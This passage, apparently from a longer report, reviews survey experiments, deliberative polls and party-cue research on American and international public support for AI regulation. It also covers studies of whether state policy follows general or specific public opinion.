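| Oppose sharing anonymised health data with private companies | Research and treatment | 48% | 41% |

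Respondents gave national competitiveness little weight against copyright, but they gave the prospect of better treatment almost as much weight as concerns about health data. The policies also differ in other ways, so the table can't show that the benefit alone explains the difference in responses. It does suggest that a rule is more popular when people find it hard to picture what they would lose, as with "slower development".

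### Choosing between whole proposals

When a question includes one cost, the pollster still decides which cost to mention. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two proposals shown side by side, and a computer picks the features of each at random. From thousands of these choices, researchers mainly estimate how much, on average, changing one feature changes a proposal's chance of being chosen while the other features vary at random.

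Suppose, for example, that proposals differ only in their purpose and in who writes the rules, and that people choose them at these invented rates:

| | Government writes the rules | Firms write the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose is safety | 60% | 56% |
| Purpose is innovation | 46% | 38% |

Changing the purpose from innovation to safety adds 14 points if the government writes the rules and 18 points if firms do, an average of 16. Having the government rather than firms write the rules adds an average of 6 points across the two purposes.

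Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used this method with 14,239 adults, at least 2,000 in each of seven countries. The proposals varied in whether they would strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. Participants made nine choices, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, after reading a short account of the benefits and risks in each area.

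Aiming at safety rather than innovation had the largest effect, at 12 points. Government authorship and international regulation each added about 3 points. Because people chose one proposal from every pair, the shares for safety and innovation must average 50%, so people chose about 56% of the proposals aimed at safety and 44% of those aimed at innovation.

Those percentages understate the preference because the two proposals in a pair sometimes had the same purpose. The survey never showed two identical proposals, so the purposes matched in three of every seven pairs. If *q* is the share of people who chose safety over innovation when the purposes differed, then (3/7 × 0.5) + (4/7 × *q*) = 0.56, and *q* is about 0.605. The same calculation gives about 53% for government over firms and for international over national regulation.

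The preference is much weaker than in Gallup's survey, where 90% of those who took a side chose safety rules. The comparison is rough, because Gallup asked people to choose between safety rules and fewer rules, while every proposal in the conjoint experiment was a form of regulation. The 12 points are also an average across seven countries, and Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety.

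| Country | Purpose | Who develops the rules | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | Safety, but not statistically significant | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
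| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

Left-right ideology did not change people's choices. Before the experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg asked how far people agreed that AI requires regulation, and neither ideology nor trust in government predicted the answers. This fits the American finding that people who distrust government often want it to regulate AI. But the ideology results combine all seven countries, so they don't show the views of Republicans separately. Well-educated, high-earning professionals and managers preferred safety less strongly than other people.

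An average effect doesn't show how many people hold a preference. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 40 always choose safety. The other 60 prefer innovation but care more about who develops the rules and at what level, so they consider a proposal's purpose only when the two proposals match on both. Among pairs with different purposes, the proposals match on both a quarter of the time, and these 60 people then choose innovation. In the other three-quarters, their choice depends on features drawn at random, so they choose safety half the time. Safety wins 40 + (60 × 0.375) = 62.5% of these contests, although 60 of the 100 people would choose innovation if nothing else differed.

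Gallup's direct question makes this unlikely in the United States, but the conjoint average alone can't rule it out. No proposal in the experiment had a price, and people couldn't choose to have no regulation. But they rated each proposal separately, and even proposals with the less popular features scored above the midpoint on average.

### Briefings with arguments on both sides

The Program for Public Consultation, at the University of Maryland, runs what it calls policymaking simulations. It briefs people on a proposal, has them rate arguments for and against it, and then asks for a decision. Experts on each side of the debate review the text beforehand. In one such survey, majorities in both parties supported proposals in Congress after hearing the case against them.

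*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Program for Public Consultation's survey of 1,202 adults, devoted its longest exercise to a proposal that AI programs pass a test before being used for important decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical cover. People rated five arguments for the proposal and five against. Between 77% and 84% found each supporting argument convincing, compared with 59% to 69% for each opposing one. The most persuasive opposing argument was that federal bureaucrats would gain excessive power and build their own bias into the tests, which 73% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats found convincing.

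Yet 79% favoured the tests, including 84% of Republicans, 81% of Democrats and 63% of independents. At least 48% of the public, and at least 57% of Republicans, must therefore have found the argument about bureaucrats convincing and still supported the tests. These people show the old split between symbolic and operational opinion on a single subject. Steven Kull, who directs the Program for Public Consultation, concluded that the public is wary of government regulation but even more wary of unconstrained AI.

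The survey can't show whether the arguments changed anyone's mind, because it asked for a decision only at the end. The closest thing to a baseline is a separate national survey of 2,509 adults in February 2026, reported in the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026). That survey described similar proposals briefly and gave no arguments.

| Proposal | With arguments, 2025: all | Democrats | Republicans | Without arguments, 2026: all | Democrats | Republicans |
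|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before use | 79% | 81% | 84% | 78% | 82% | 78% |
| Audits of AI already in use | 78% | 78% | 82% | 74% | 77% | 73% |
| Labels on deepfakes | 80% | 81% | 83% | 86% | 88% | 89% |
| No deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 80% | 78% | 83% | 82% | 83% | 85% |
| Treaty against fully autonomous weapons | 74% | 77% | 75% | 79% | 82% | 81% |

Support was about the same whether or not people read arguments, except for the labels and the treaty, which had less support among people who did. The other differences were no more than about four points, which could be chance with samples of this size. The 2025 survey also spelled out what the treaty would involve, including inspections by a United Nations agency, so the extra detail may have mattered as much as the arguments. The survey gave no arguments specifically about audits, although people had just read ten about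 testing.

The two surveys questioned different people six months apart. The second, reported in the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), was not a neutral baseline because its wording mentioned the aims of the tests, such as protecting data and preventing bias, but none of the drawbacks. The report also explains that the program picked its 2026 questions because the policies had won support from both parties in earlier surveys that briefed respondents. A rule that had lost support once people heard the arguments would probably not have been on the list. A better test would randomly assign half of one sample to see the arguments.

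Some of the support was also mild. Before deciding, people rated how acceptable they found the tests, from 0 to 10, with 5 meaning "just tolerable". While 79% favoured the tests, 70% gave a score above 5. The gap was wider among independents, with 63% in favour and 52% scoring above 5.

Party differences were small in 2025, but their direction had reversed since 2024. In February 2024, under Joe Biden, a Program for Public Consultation survey of 3,610 registered voters found 81% in favour of the same kind of tests, including 88% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans. By the summer of 2025, under Donald Trump, Republicans were slightly more supportive than Democrats. The first survey covered registered voters and the second all adults, which may explain some of the change. According to the program's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, support in 2025 was 74% in the most Republican-leaning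 states and 85% in the most Democratic-leaning ones, although Republicans nationally were at least as supportive as Democrats.

These proposals were mostly about AI that makes decisions on loans, jobs and benefits. The closest question to frontier AI oversight was a 2026 one about an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI, which 77% favoured, including 82% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans. People answered it without hearing any arguments. The simulation therefore shows that support for testing everyday decision-making systems holds after people hear criticism, but the evidence of support for rules on the most capable models is weaker.

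### Rating messages as they play

Stone's British survey also tested arguments, but only for their appeal. People rated the persuasiveness of five policy messages from moment to moment on a scale of 0 to 100, a technique campaign researchers call dial testing. A message calling for an independent regulator scored 72.7, and messages about protecting copyright, investing in infrastructure and safeguarding workers scored between 71 and 76.

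The messages with the highest scores all named someone responsible, a tangible consequence and a remedy. Those that offered hope without a plan scored well while people were listening, but their ratings fell sharply on reflection and split along party lines. A poll that records a first reaction could miss such changes. All five messages scored lowest with the group that Diffusion calls the Uncertain Middle, people without settled views on AI, who would be an obvious target for a campaign.

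A high score shows that a message sounds persuasive, but not that it changes what people want the government to do. The report is written to advise campaigners for AI rules, so its tests are most useful as evidence of which arguments for regulation people like. They provide little evidence of how those arguments would fare against a well-made opposing message.

### Deliberative polls

In a deliberative poll, a sample of the public receives briefing materials, discusses the subject in small moderated groups and then answers a questionnaire. A control group answers the questionnaire without joining the discussions, which helps researchers separate the effect of deliberation from changes in opinion that would have happened anyway.

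*A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a deliberation that the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held in October 2025 on the Colorado Consumer AI Act, a state law on AI systems that make decisions about people. The 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado discussed AI in work, healthcare and housing, and the legal duties of the companies that make and use it. The control groups had 273 and 67 people. Groups this small can reveal only large shifts, since even a simple random sample of 202 has a margin of error of about seven points, and one of 52 about 14.

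In November 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 503 people in the United States and India to discuss AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. In discussion they were open to the riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. People who reason this way want rules because they want to use the technology, which may help explain why many Americans who like AI also want more regulation of it.

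Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* reports that an earlier deliberative poll on chatbots, which the lab ran with Meta, left participants with more positive views of AI. Discussion can therefore improve people's views of AI without necessarily reducing their support for regulating it.

Deliberative polls probably give the best evidence of what people would think after careful consideration. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* reports that moderated discussion among people with different views can reduce polarisation, even on highly contested issues, but that the wider public rarely deliberates in such conditions. The results of these polls are therefore a poor forecast of how the public will react to a legislator's vote.

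### What a real campaign would add

The Program for Public Consultation showed people five arguments for each side of the testing debate, once each. In a political campaign, one side may spend far more than the other and repeat its best argument for months. An industry campaign against testing could use the argument about federal bureaucrats, which most people in both parties already find convincing, and leave out the case for the rule. The California Chamber of Commerce did much the same in its poll on SB 1047.

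Costs are also vaguer in surveys than in real life. People who read the arguments about testing saw a warning that AI companies would pass on their costs to consumers, but no estimate of what a household would pay. A conjoint experiment could include a figure by adding a random monthly price to each proposal. If each extra dollar lowered a proposal's chance of being chosen by 0.6 points, for example, the 12-point effect of safety would be worth about $20 a month. Researchers could then see whether people still supported a proposal at a plausible estimate of its cost, though agreeing to pay in a survey is different from actually paying.

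Gallup, Lundgren and Tallberg, and the Program for Public Consultation also described the policies without naming the politicians or parties behind them, so respondents had no reason to think that supporting a rule meant siding with the other party and could judge it on its merits.

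## Whether party cues will divide opinion on AI rules

People who know little about a proposal can still form a view by learning who supports it and who opposes it. Political scientists call this information a cue. An AI rule that now has majority support in both parties might lose it if Republican and Democratic leaders took opposite sides on the rule.

### Experiments on following a party

The best-known evidence comes from the four studies in *Party Over Policy* (Cohen, 2003). For the first, Cohen recruited 48 liberal and 31 conservative students who had strong feelings about welfare. Each student read what looked like a newspaper report on a state welfare plan. In one version the plan paid a family with one child almost $800 a month for up to eight years, and added health insurance, food stamps, job training and college tuition. In the other it paid $250 a month for at most a year and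 a half, with few extras. No real programme was more generous than the first plan or harsher than the second.

Cohen also varied which party supported the plan. Half the students read that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans were in favour, and half read the reverse. Students rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour). Liberals gave it 5.46 on average when Democrats supported it and 3.15 when Democrats opposed it. Conservatives gave it 5.49 with Republican support and 2.69 without. Whether the plan was generous or harsh did not significantly affect which side liked it.

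The students didn't think their party had influenced them. Asked how much each factor had contributed to their opinion, on a scale of 1 to 7, they rated the plan's details at 5.71 and what a typical Democrat or Republican believes at 3.25. Polls that ask voters whether a party's position would change their minds are therefore poor evidence of whether it would.

The effect is very large, but the conditions favoured it. Cohen chose committed partisans, told them that the parties were almost unanimous, and gave them quotations from politicians on each side. He analysed answers from only 72 students in this study. Every participant saw party positions, so the gap of two to three points is the difference between answers when a party supported the policy and when it opposed it. It doesn't show how far either position moved people from their starting point.

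Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues, so researchers could run a similar test with a real politician. Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, told some respondents about a liberal statement by Trump and others about a conservative one, and asked a control group for its views without mentioning him. In an example from BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?*, people in the liberal group read that Trump supported raising the minimum wage above $10 an hour before saying whether they did. Many people in both groups moved towards the position attributed to Trump. Those most likely to follow him in either direction were strong Republicans, self-described conservatives, people who approved of him and people who knew little about politics.

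The last group matters for Ellis and Stimson's account of symbolic opinion. If people who call themselves conservative will support a liberal policy because Trump does, the label reflects which side they are on more than which policies they want. A Republican president could then also raise support for an AI rule as easily as lower it.

Gabriel Lenz looked for the same behaviour in real campaigns in *Follow the Leader?* (2012). He used surveys that interviewed the same voters before and after an issue became prominent, such as George W. Bush's proposal in 2000 to let workers invest part of their Social Security contributions in the stock market. He tested whether voters' opinions in the first interview predicted a change of candidate by the second, and whether their initial choice of candidate predicted a change of opinion. He found little evidence that voters changed candidates to match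 their policy views, and a good deal that they tended to adopt the policies of the politician they already preferred. Voters did, however, judge politicians on their performance in office.

Researchers have found similar effects for other policies. In *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, Nemčok, Wass and Vesa used two structural reforms in Finland as a natural experiment and found that voters' views shifted in response to welfare reforms that their preferred parties began. Ma and Miles (2025) randomly varied the parties' positions on a hypothetical American trade agreement. Support fell significantly when people learned that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party supported it. An AI bill could therefore lose Republican support because Democrats sponsored it, even if Republican leaders never criticised it.

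### What limits the effect

People can still be persuaded by arguments that their party's leader opposes. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested this in a 2023 study of 4,531 Americans, using 48 messages with arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues. They told some participants that the leader of their party, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view to the message. The leaders often moved opinion more than the messages did, but the messages were about as persuasive when the leader disagreed as when people heard nothing about the leader.

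Suppose a leader's opposition lowers support for a rule by 10 points and a good argument raises it by 4. If the two effects add up, as these results suggest, support will fall by 6 points among people who hear both. If partisans rejected whatever their leader opposed, the argument would not move them and their support would fall by 10 points. When a party's leaders oppose an AI rule, advocates of the rule would still gain some support by making the case to the party's voters, but might not gain enough to offset the leaders' opposition.

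Information about the policy itself can also weaken the cue. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) summarises an experiment by Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, in which people who received clear policy information relied less on their party. Encouraging people to think harder about politics made no measurable difference. The finding on information conflicts with Cohen's study, in which students had clear information about the welfare plan but the party's position still outweighed it. This may be because Cohen's participants were unusually partisan and the disagreement he described was unusually complete.

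Cohen writes that a party is more influential when the merits of a policy are open to interpretation and the issue seems relevant to the party. Rules for frontier AI easily meet the first condition, because few people know what a safety test for a model involves. The second depends on whether voters come to see AI as an issue that divides Republicans from Democrats.

### Preemption with and without party names

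The parties' leaders have most clearly taken sides over preemption, meaning a federal law or order that stops states from making or enforcing their own rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate later removed that provision. Republicans tried again that autumn with the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports that after both attempts failed, Trump signed an order telling officials to propose a national framework to Congress. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Schneier on Security) argues that Trump's moves drew the party lines on AI for the 2026 midterm elections.

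Republican voters initially leaned against the ten-year ban that Trump backed. Two polls in 2025 asked about it without naming a party. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 50% of Republicans opposed including the ban in the budget bill and 31% supported including it. In the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025), 44% of Trump voters opposed the ban, 23% supported it and 33% were unsure.

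Both organisations campaigned against the ban, but the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that studies marriage and children, used a short and neutral question. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, also asked a much more loaded one, and 78% of Republicans agreed that AI was exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". That is 28 points more than the 50% who opposed the provision, which shows how much the description mattered, even when it didn't mention a party.

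In November 2025, Demand Progress asked about preemption several times in one survey, sometimes naming the parties and sometimes not.

| What the question described | Democrats for state rules | Democrats against | Republicans for state rules | Republicans against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bill to stop states from passing AI laws, with no party named | 57% | 30% | 47% | 41% |
| A Republican plan to add the ban to the defence bill, with each party's argument | 65% | 16% | 32% | 44% |
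| Whether Democrats should reject the defence bill if Republicans insist on the ban | 71% | 15% | 18% | 60% |
| A federal minimum that states can add to, or a single national standard | 61% | 24% | 38% | 46% |
| Whether states could add rules to a federal standard that included transparency requirements | 64% | 22% | 44% | 40% |

Republicans backed state rules by six points when the question did not name the parties. When a later question did, they sided with their party by 12 points, and the gap between Democratic and Republican support for state rules grew from 10 points to 33. This looks like cue-taking, but Demand Progress did not randomly assign the wording. The later question also gave arguments about innovation and national security and tied the issue to military funding, which Republicans might want to protect whatever they thought of AI.

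Among Republicans, support for state rules fell by 15 points, but support for the party's position rose by only three. The share who were not sure rose from 11% to 25%. If the party names caused these changes, they mostly made Republicans less sure.

After the questions about the defence bill, Demand Progress asked two that named no party. Republicans preferred a single national standard by 46% to 38%, but on the last question they leaned slightly towards letting states add rules, so hearing about the parties had not settled their opinion. The number of respondents fell from 2,257 at the start to 1,468 on the last question, so some of the shift may be due to who dropped out.

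Democrats also seem to have reacted to Trump's name. Demand Progress told them that he and some Republicans were the bill's main sponsors, and 71% said Democratic leaders should oppose it, while 14% said they should support it. On the earlier question, which did not mention Trump, 30% of Democrats had sided with the ban. The comparison is rough because one question asked for people's own view and the other asked what their leaders should do. Demand Progress could have measured the effect directly with a split-ballot experiment that varied only the mention of Trump.

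People who oppose preemption don't necessarily want the states in charge. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, 15% wanted the states to, and 33% were unsure. Republicans preferred the federal government to the states by 47% to 15%, and Democrats by 57% to 15%. In Common Sense Media's poll, 73% of voters wanted both levels of government to regulate. A Republican leader who combined limits on state laws with a strong national standard might therefore get a better response than one who proposed only the limits.

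### Statements and candidates

In January 2026 Toscano and Stone, of the Institute for Family Studies, reported a survey of almost 6,200 Americans that included five statements about AI by public figures. The table shows what voters thought of the statements.

| Speaker | Message | Agree |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must develop moral judgement and respect life | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against working people and serves a rich elite | 44% |
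| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Faster scientific progress from AI will greatly improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI | The country should cut red tape to help its companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

Toscano and Stone removed the speakers' names, so their results measure only how the messages sounded to respondents, not whether a pope or a Republican senator can lead opinion. The pope's message is also the hardest to object to, since someone who wants no regulation could still agree that engineers should have a conscience. Andreessen's statement divided people almost evenly, with 31% disagreeing. To test the speakers' influence, Toscano and Stone would have had to show each statement with its author's name to some respondents and without it to others.

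They did randomly assign each respondent to consider either the Democratic or the Republican candidate in their district, and to be told that the candidate held one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centres. Respondents then said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Supporters of both parties rewarded candidates of their own party who favoured liability.

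Republican voters' reactions to preemption, a ban on state AI laws, varied by state. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, they punished Republican candidates who supported it, while in the states where he did worst, they favoured such candidates. One possible reason is that preemption would restrict Republican legislatures in the first group and Democratic ones in the second. If so, how Republican voters respond to their party's position depends on which party runs their state.

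This is the closest thing to a party experiment on AI rules, but it measured how a policy changes support for a candidate, not how a party changes support for a policy. Toscano and Stone warn that people's reports of how they would vote deserve some scepticism, and Lenz's work gives another reason for it. The same scepticism applies to the 62% of Democrats who told Demand Progress that they would be less likely to support their own Democratic representative for backing Trump's bill, since many might find a reason to accept the bill instead.

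### How AI bills became partisan in the states

Voters can follow party cues only once the parties disagree, and state legislatures have had more time than Congress to divide along party lines. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and studied four cases of AI regulation that passed between 2019 and 2022.

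In the survey, the parties agreed on general aims but divided over how to achieve them. Of the legislators, 96% supported careful management of AI and 65% thought it better to start regulating now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation to lighter oversight, compared with 38% of Republicans. Republicans were also 31 points less likely to want more government capacity and expertise in AI. Only about 2% of the legislators that Jacobson and colleagues contacted took part. The sample included roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the survey could easily have missed a party difference of 15 points.

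The cases show how a divisive bill can win support from both parties. In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on software that predicts whether defendants are safe to release before trial. Its supporters first talked about racial bias, and some legislators denied that there was any. The sponsor, a Republican, then argued instead that nobody could see how the software worked. Legislators dropped a requirement to show that the tools were free of bias, kept a requirement to open them to public inspection, and passed the bill unanimously.

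In 2019, both parties in Illinois supported a law requiring employers to tell job applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment requiring some employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity. The amendment imposed no penalties, but it connected AI to an argument about race that the parties had been having for decades.

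The contrast is clearest in Colorado. A 2021 bill on discrimination in insurance pricing set ten insurance associations against twelve civil rights and consumer groups, and passed on a party-line vote. In 2022, a bill that restricted facial recognition by police and schools won Republican votes, including some from legislators who had opposed the insurance bill. Six academics testified for it, and only two witnesses, both from the industry that makes the software, spoke against it.

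Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can split the parties: how supporters define the problem, the policy tools they choose, who takes part, and which existing policy area the bill falls into. They add that early agreement may have been shallow. Republicans could accept notice and consent as light duties that implicitly approved the use of AI, while Democrats could accept them as a first step towards something stronger. All four laws they studied had passed, so the cases can't show how often party conflict stopped a bill, and none of them dealt with frontier AI.

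Prothro and Grigg found a similar pattern, in which respondents agreed on principles but disagreed about how to apply them. The features of frontier AI rules most likely to divide opinion are those that bring in an old dispute, such as a new federal agency, lawsuits against companies or rules on bias. A requirement to disclose safety tests is less tied to such disputes.

### Experiments on AI itself

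No published experiment appears to have randomly attached a party's endorsement to an AI rule and measured whether opinion of the rule changed, though several come close.

The largest of these studies, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. It randomly assigned them to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about AI and automation, or no statement. Among those who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

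The statements brought people's views closer together. Those who started with a favourable view of the technology reacted more to the pessimistic statement, and those who started with an unfavourable view reacted more to the optimistic one. Optimistic and balanced statements also made people about three points less willing to sign an online petition. Battiston and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why parties have not made AI a central issue. But the study presented the statements as fictitious and named no party, so nobody had to choose between an argument and their own party. The interviews also took place before the fight over preemption.

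Other studies concern parties but don't test the effect of their endorsements. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) reports an experiment on reactions to a party's misconduct, in which people were randomly told about deceptive uses of AI by either Democratic or Republican candidates. They were also asked about halting the development of powerful AI. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) finds that supporters of the Democrats in the United States and the Greens in Germany favor AI moderation more than other voters do, and attributes this partly to party leaders. The evidence is a correlation, and people may equally have chosen those parties because they already held such views. In August, Wang (2026) registered an experiment, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, in which people reflect on their economic or cultural identity before answering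 questions about AI policy. It doesn't use party labels.

In May 2026, the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, gave 750 Republican voters a cue in favour of regulation. It told them that Trump was considering a plan for the government to test advanced AI systems for national security risks before release, and 77% supported the plan while 13% opposed it. Trump's name may have raised support, but so may the previous question, which was about terrorists and hostile governments exploiting AI, and no comparison group read about the plan without his name. In the Program for Public Consultation's 2026 survey, 78% of Republicans supported a different kind of test with no mention of Trump, so these polls show no sign of a large boost from his name.

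### Whether the parties have begun to divide

Annenberg's two surveys in 2026 give the best measure of a recent trend, because they asked the same question of mostly the same people.

| Share saying | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | February–March | 77% | 53% | 24 points |
| | June–July | 80% | 58% | 22 points |
| They oppose new data centres in their area | February–March | 57% | 39% | 18 points |
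| | June–July | 69% | 54% | 15 points |

The gap on regulation barely moved. Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people each time, so with samples of this size the gap would have had to change by somewhat less than ten points to stand out from chance. Opposition to data centres rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, which shows that opinion can move quickly without polarising. But four months under one president is a short period, and a gap of more than 20 points is already large.

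Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found in September 2026 that Democrats had a significant advantage on AI. This advantage doesn't show that voters disagree about policy, and 64% of likely voters wanted the government to regulate AI, up from 61% in March. It may just reflect Democrats doing well in general, since Rasmussen had them eight points ahead in its midterm forecast and leading on national security around the same time. The advantage could still encourage division later by giving Democrats a reason to campaign on AI and Republicans a reason to attack their proposals.

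The parties have moved apart on some questions around regulation. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats had roughly the same view of AI companies in the 2024 Axios Harris reputation survey, and that Democrats have since become much more negative and Republicans more positive. Pew Research Center (2025) found that by March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, Republicans had overtaken Democrats in trusting the United States to regulate AI. In May 2026, Fox News (2026) found that six in ten Democrats wanted the country to coordinate with others on AI regulation, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone.

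National totals could hide a much sharper partisan split on regulation. Suppose Republican leaders opposed more AI regulation, Democratic leaders supported it, and 14% of each party's voters adopted their leaders' position regardless of their earlier views. Starting from Annenberg's summer figures, Democratic support would rise from 80% to 83% and Republican support would fall from 58% to 50%, widening the gap from 22 points to 33. If the two parties were the same size, their combined support would fall only from 69% to 66%. But Republican legislators answer mostly to Republican voters, and voting for AI rules would no longer be safe for them without a majority of those voters in favour.

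## Studies of whether policy follows general or specific opinion

Public support for an AI rule matters to its sponsors only if opinion affects what legislatures do. Political scientists measure that effect in two ways. Responsiveness is how far policy moves with opinion, for example whether the states where a law is most popular are the most likely to have it. Congruence is whether policy matches what the majority wants. Either can exist without the other, as a hypothetical example with five states and two AI laws shows.

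| State | Support for a testing law | Has the law | Support for a disclosure law | Has the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | No | 52% | Yes |
| B | 60% | No | 58% | Yes |
| C | 65% | No | 64% | Yes |
| D | 70% | Yes | 70% | Yes |
| E | 75% | Yes | 76% | Yes |

Policy on testing responds to opinion, because the two states with the law are the two where it is most popular. But a majority wants the law in all five states, so policy is congruent with majority opinion in only two. Policy on disclosure is congruent in all five states but does not respond to opinion, since all five have the law regardless of how popular it is.

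A legislature that decided by coin toss would match the majority about half the time, so a congruence rate near 50% is poor evidence that majorities influence policy. People who cite a poll with 75% support for an AI rule usually expect congruence, but the strongest evidence that opinion matters is about responsiveness, meaning whether policy shifts when opinion does.

### Ideology and policy mood

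The classic study of general opinion is *Statehouse Democracy* (1993), in which Robert Erikson, Gerald Wright and John McIver pooled years of national surveys to estimate how many people in each state called themselves liberal or conservative. They compared these estimates with how liberal each state's policies were overall. They concluded that state opinion was "virtually the only cause of the net ideological tendency of policy".

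Their predictor was what Ellis and Stimson call symbolic opinion, so general attitudes do predict policy in one sense. States where more people call themselves liberal have more liberal laws overall. The label can predict this even if it misrepresents what people want, because it only has to rank the states correctly. If an extra 15% of people in every state called themselves conservative, the ranking would stay the same.

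For the same reason, the label can't show whether any state's laws are as liberal as its people would like. Lax and Phillips (2009), in *Gay Rights in the States*, object that general measures of ideology and policy have no common scale, so the two can be strongly correlated even if every state's policy is more liberal, or more conservative, than its people want.

At the national level, Stimson, MacKuen and Erikson (1995), in *Dynamic Representation*, examined whether policy changes after opinion does. They used Stimson's index of policy mood, which combines the answers to many survey questions into a yearly measure of how much government the public wants. They describe mood affecting policy both through elections, which replace some politicians, and through politicians who adjust before an election to avoid being voted out.

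The national mood index is a general measure built from specific questions. By 2010 its database held 364 questions that pollsters had asked 7,693 times, on subjects such as schools, the environment, business regulation and aid to minorities, according to *Beyond the Thermostat* (Coggins, Stimson and colleagues, 2018). In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Stimson calls what the index measures operational ideology. So the finding that policy follows the national mood shows that it follows the total of people's specific preferences, but doesn't show that it follows their reactions to the word "regulation".

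Devin Caughey and Christopher Warshaw studied differences between states and changes over time from 1936 to 2014. MIT News reports that they found a clear relationship between public sentiment and state policy, although it was stronger outside the South and did not seem to come from structural reforms to government. Large policy shifts came from many years of small adjustments. According to the Niskanen Center's *Can State Politicians Be Held Accountable to the Public*, their later book, *Dynamic Democracy*, supports both mechanisms that Stimson and colleagues describe. State policy has become more responsive, partly because elections change who holds power and partly because officials follow opinion between elections. If AI policy follows the same pattern, a lack of laws in 2026 wouldn't show that legislatures were ignoring the polls of 2025.

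### Opinion on particular policies

None of these studies can show whether a state with 70% support for a particular law is likely to pass it. Lax and Phillips tested this for eight gay rights policies. National polls include too few people from small states to measure opinion there directly, so Lax and Phillips combined 41 polls from 1999 to 2008, with about 80,000 answers, and used multilevel regression and poststratification to estimate opinion in each state.

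The method first uses a statistical model to estimate how support varies with people's race, sex, age, education and state. It then weights those estimates by how many people of each type live in each state. For example, if 80% of people under 45 support a policy and 50% of older people do, support would be 68% in a state where 60% of adults are under 45 and 62% in a state where 40% are. Lax and Phillips did this with 96 types of person in each state.

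The table gives their estimates of opinion and the number of states whose policy matched the majority. They coded most state laws as of June 2009, when same-sex marriage was legal in five states.

| Policy | Average support | States with the policy | States where policy matched the majority | Support needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on housing discrimination | 75% | 20 | 20 | 77% |
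| Hate crime laws that cover gay people | 70% | 31 | 31 | 68% |
| Ban on job discrimination | 62% | 20 | 22 | 64% |
| Health benefits for state employees' partners | 59% | 14 | 16 | 63% |
| Civil unions | 49% | 11 | 37 | 57% |
| No law against sodomy | 45% | 35 | 32 | 37% |
| Adoption by a second parent | 43% | 9 | 43 | 51% |
| Same-sex marriage | 39% | 5 | 46 | 58% |

The last column is calculated from the curves that Lax and Phillips fitted. If *x* is the percentage of a state's people who support a policy, the estimated chance that the state has it is 1/(1 + e^−(*a* + *bx*)), which equals 50% when *x* = −*a*/*b*. For housing, *a* is −64.98 and *b* is 0.84, so a state had an estimated 50% chance of having the law when about 77% of its people supported it.

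Housing policy was responsive to opinion but often not congruent with it. Housing had the steepest curve of the eight policies, so small differences in support greatly changed a state's chance of having the law. Yet 30 states lacked the law, although a majority in every state wanted it. Same-sex marriage had the least support and the most congruence, mainly because most states had majorities against it and no such law. Across all eight policies, state law matched majority opinion in 62% of cases.

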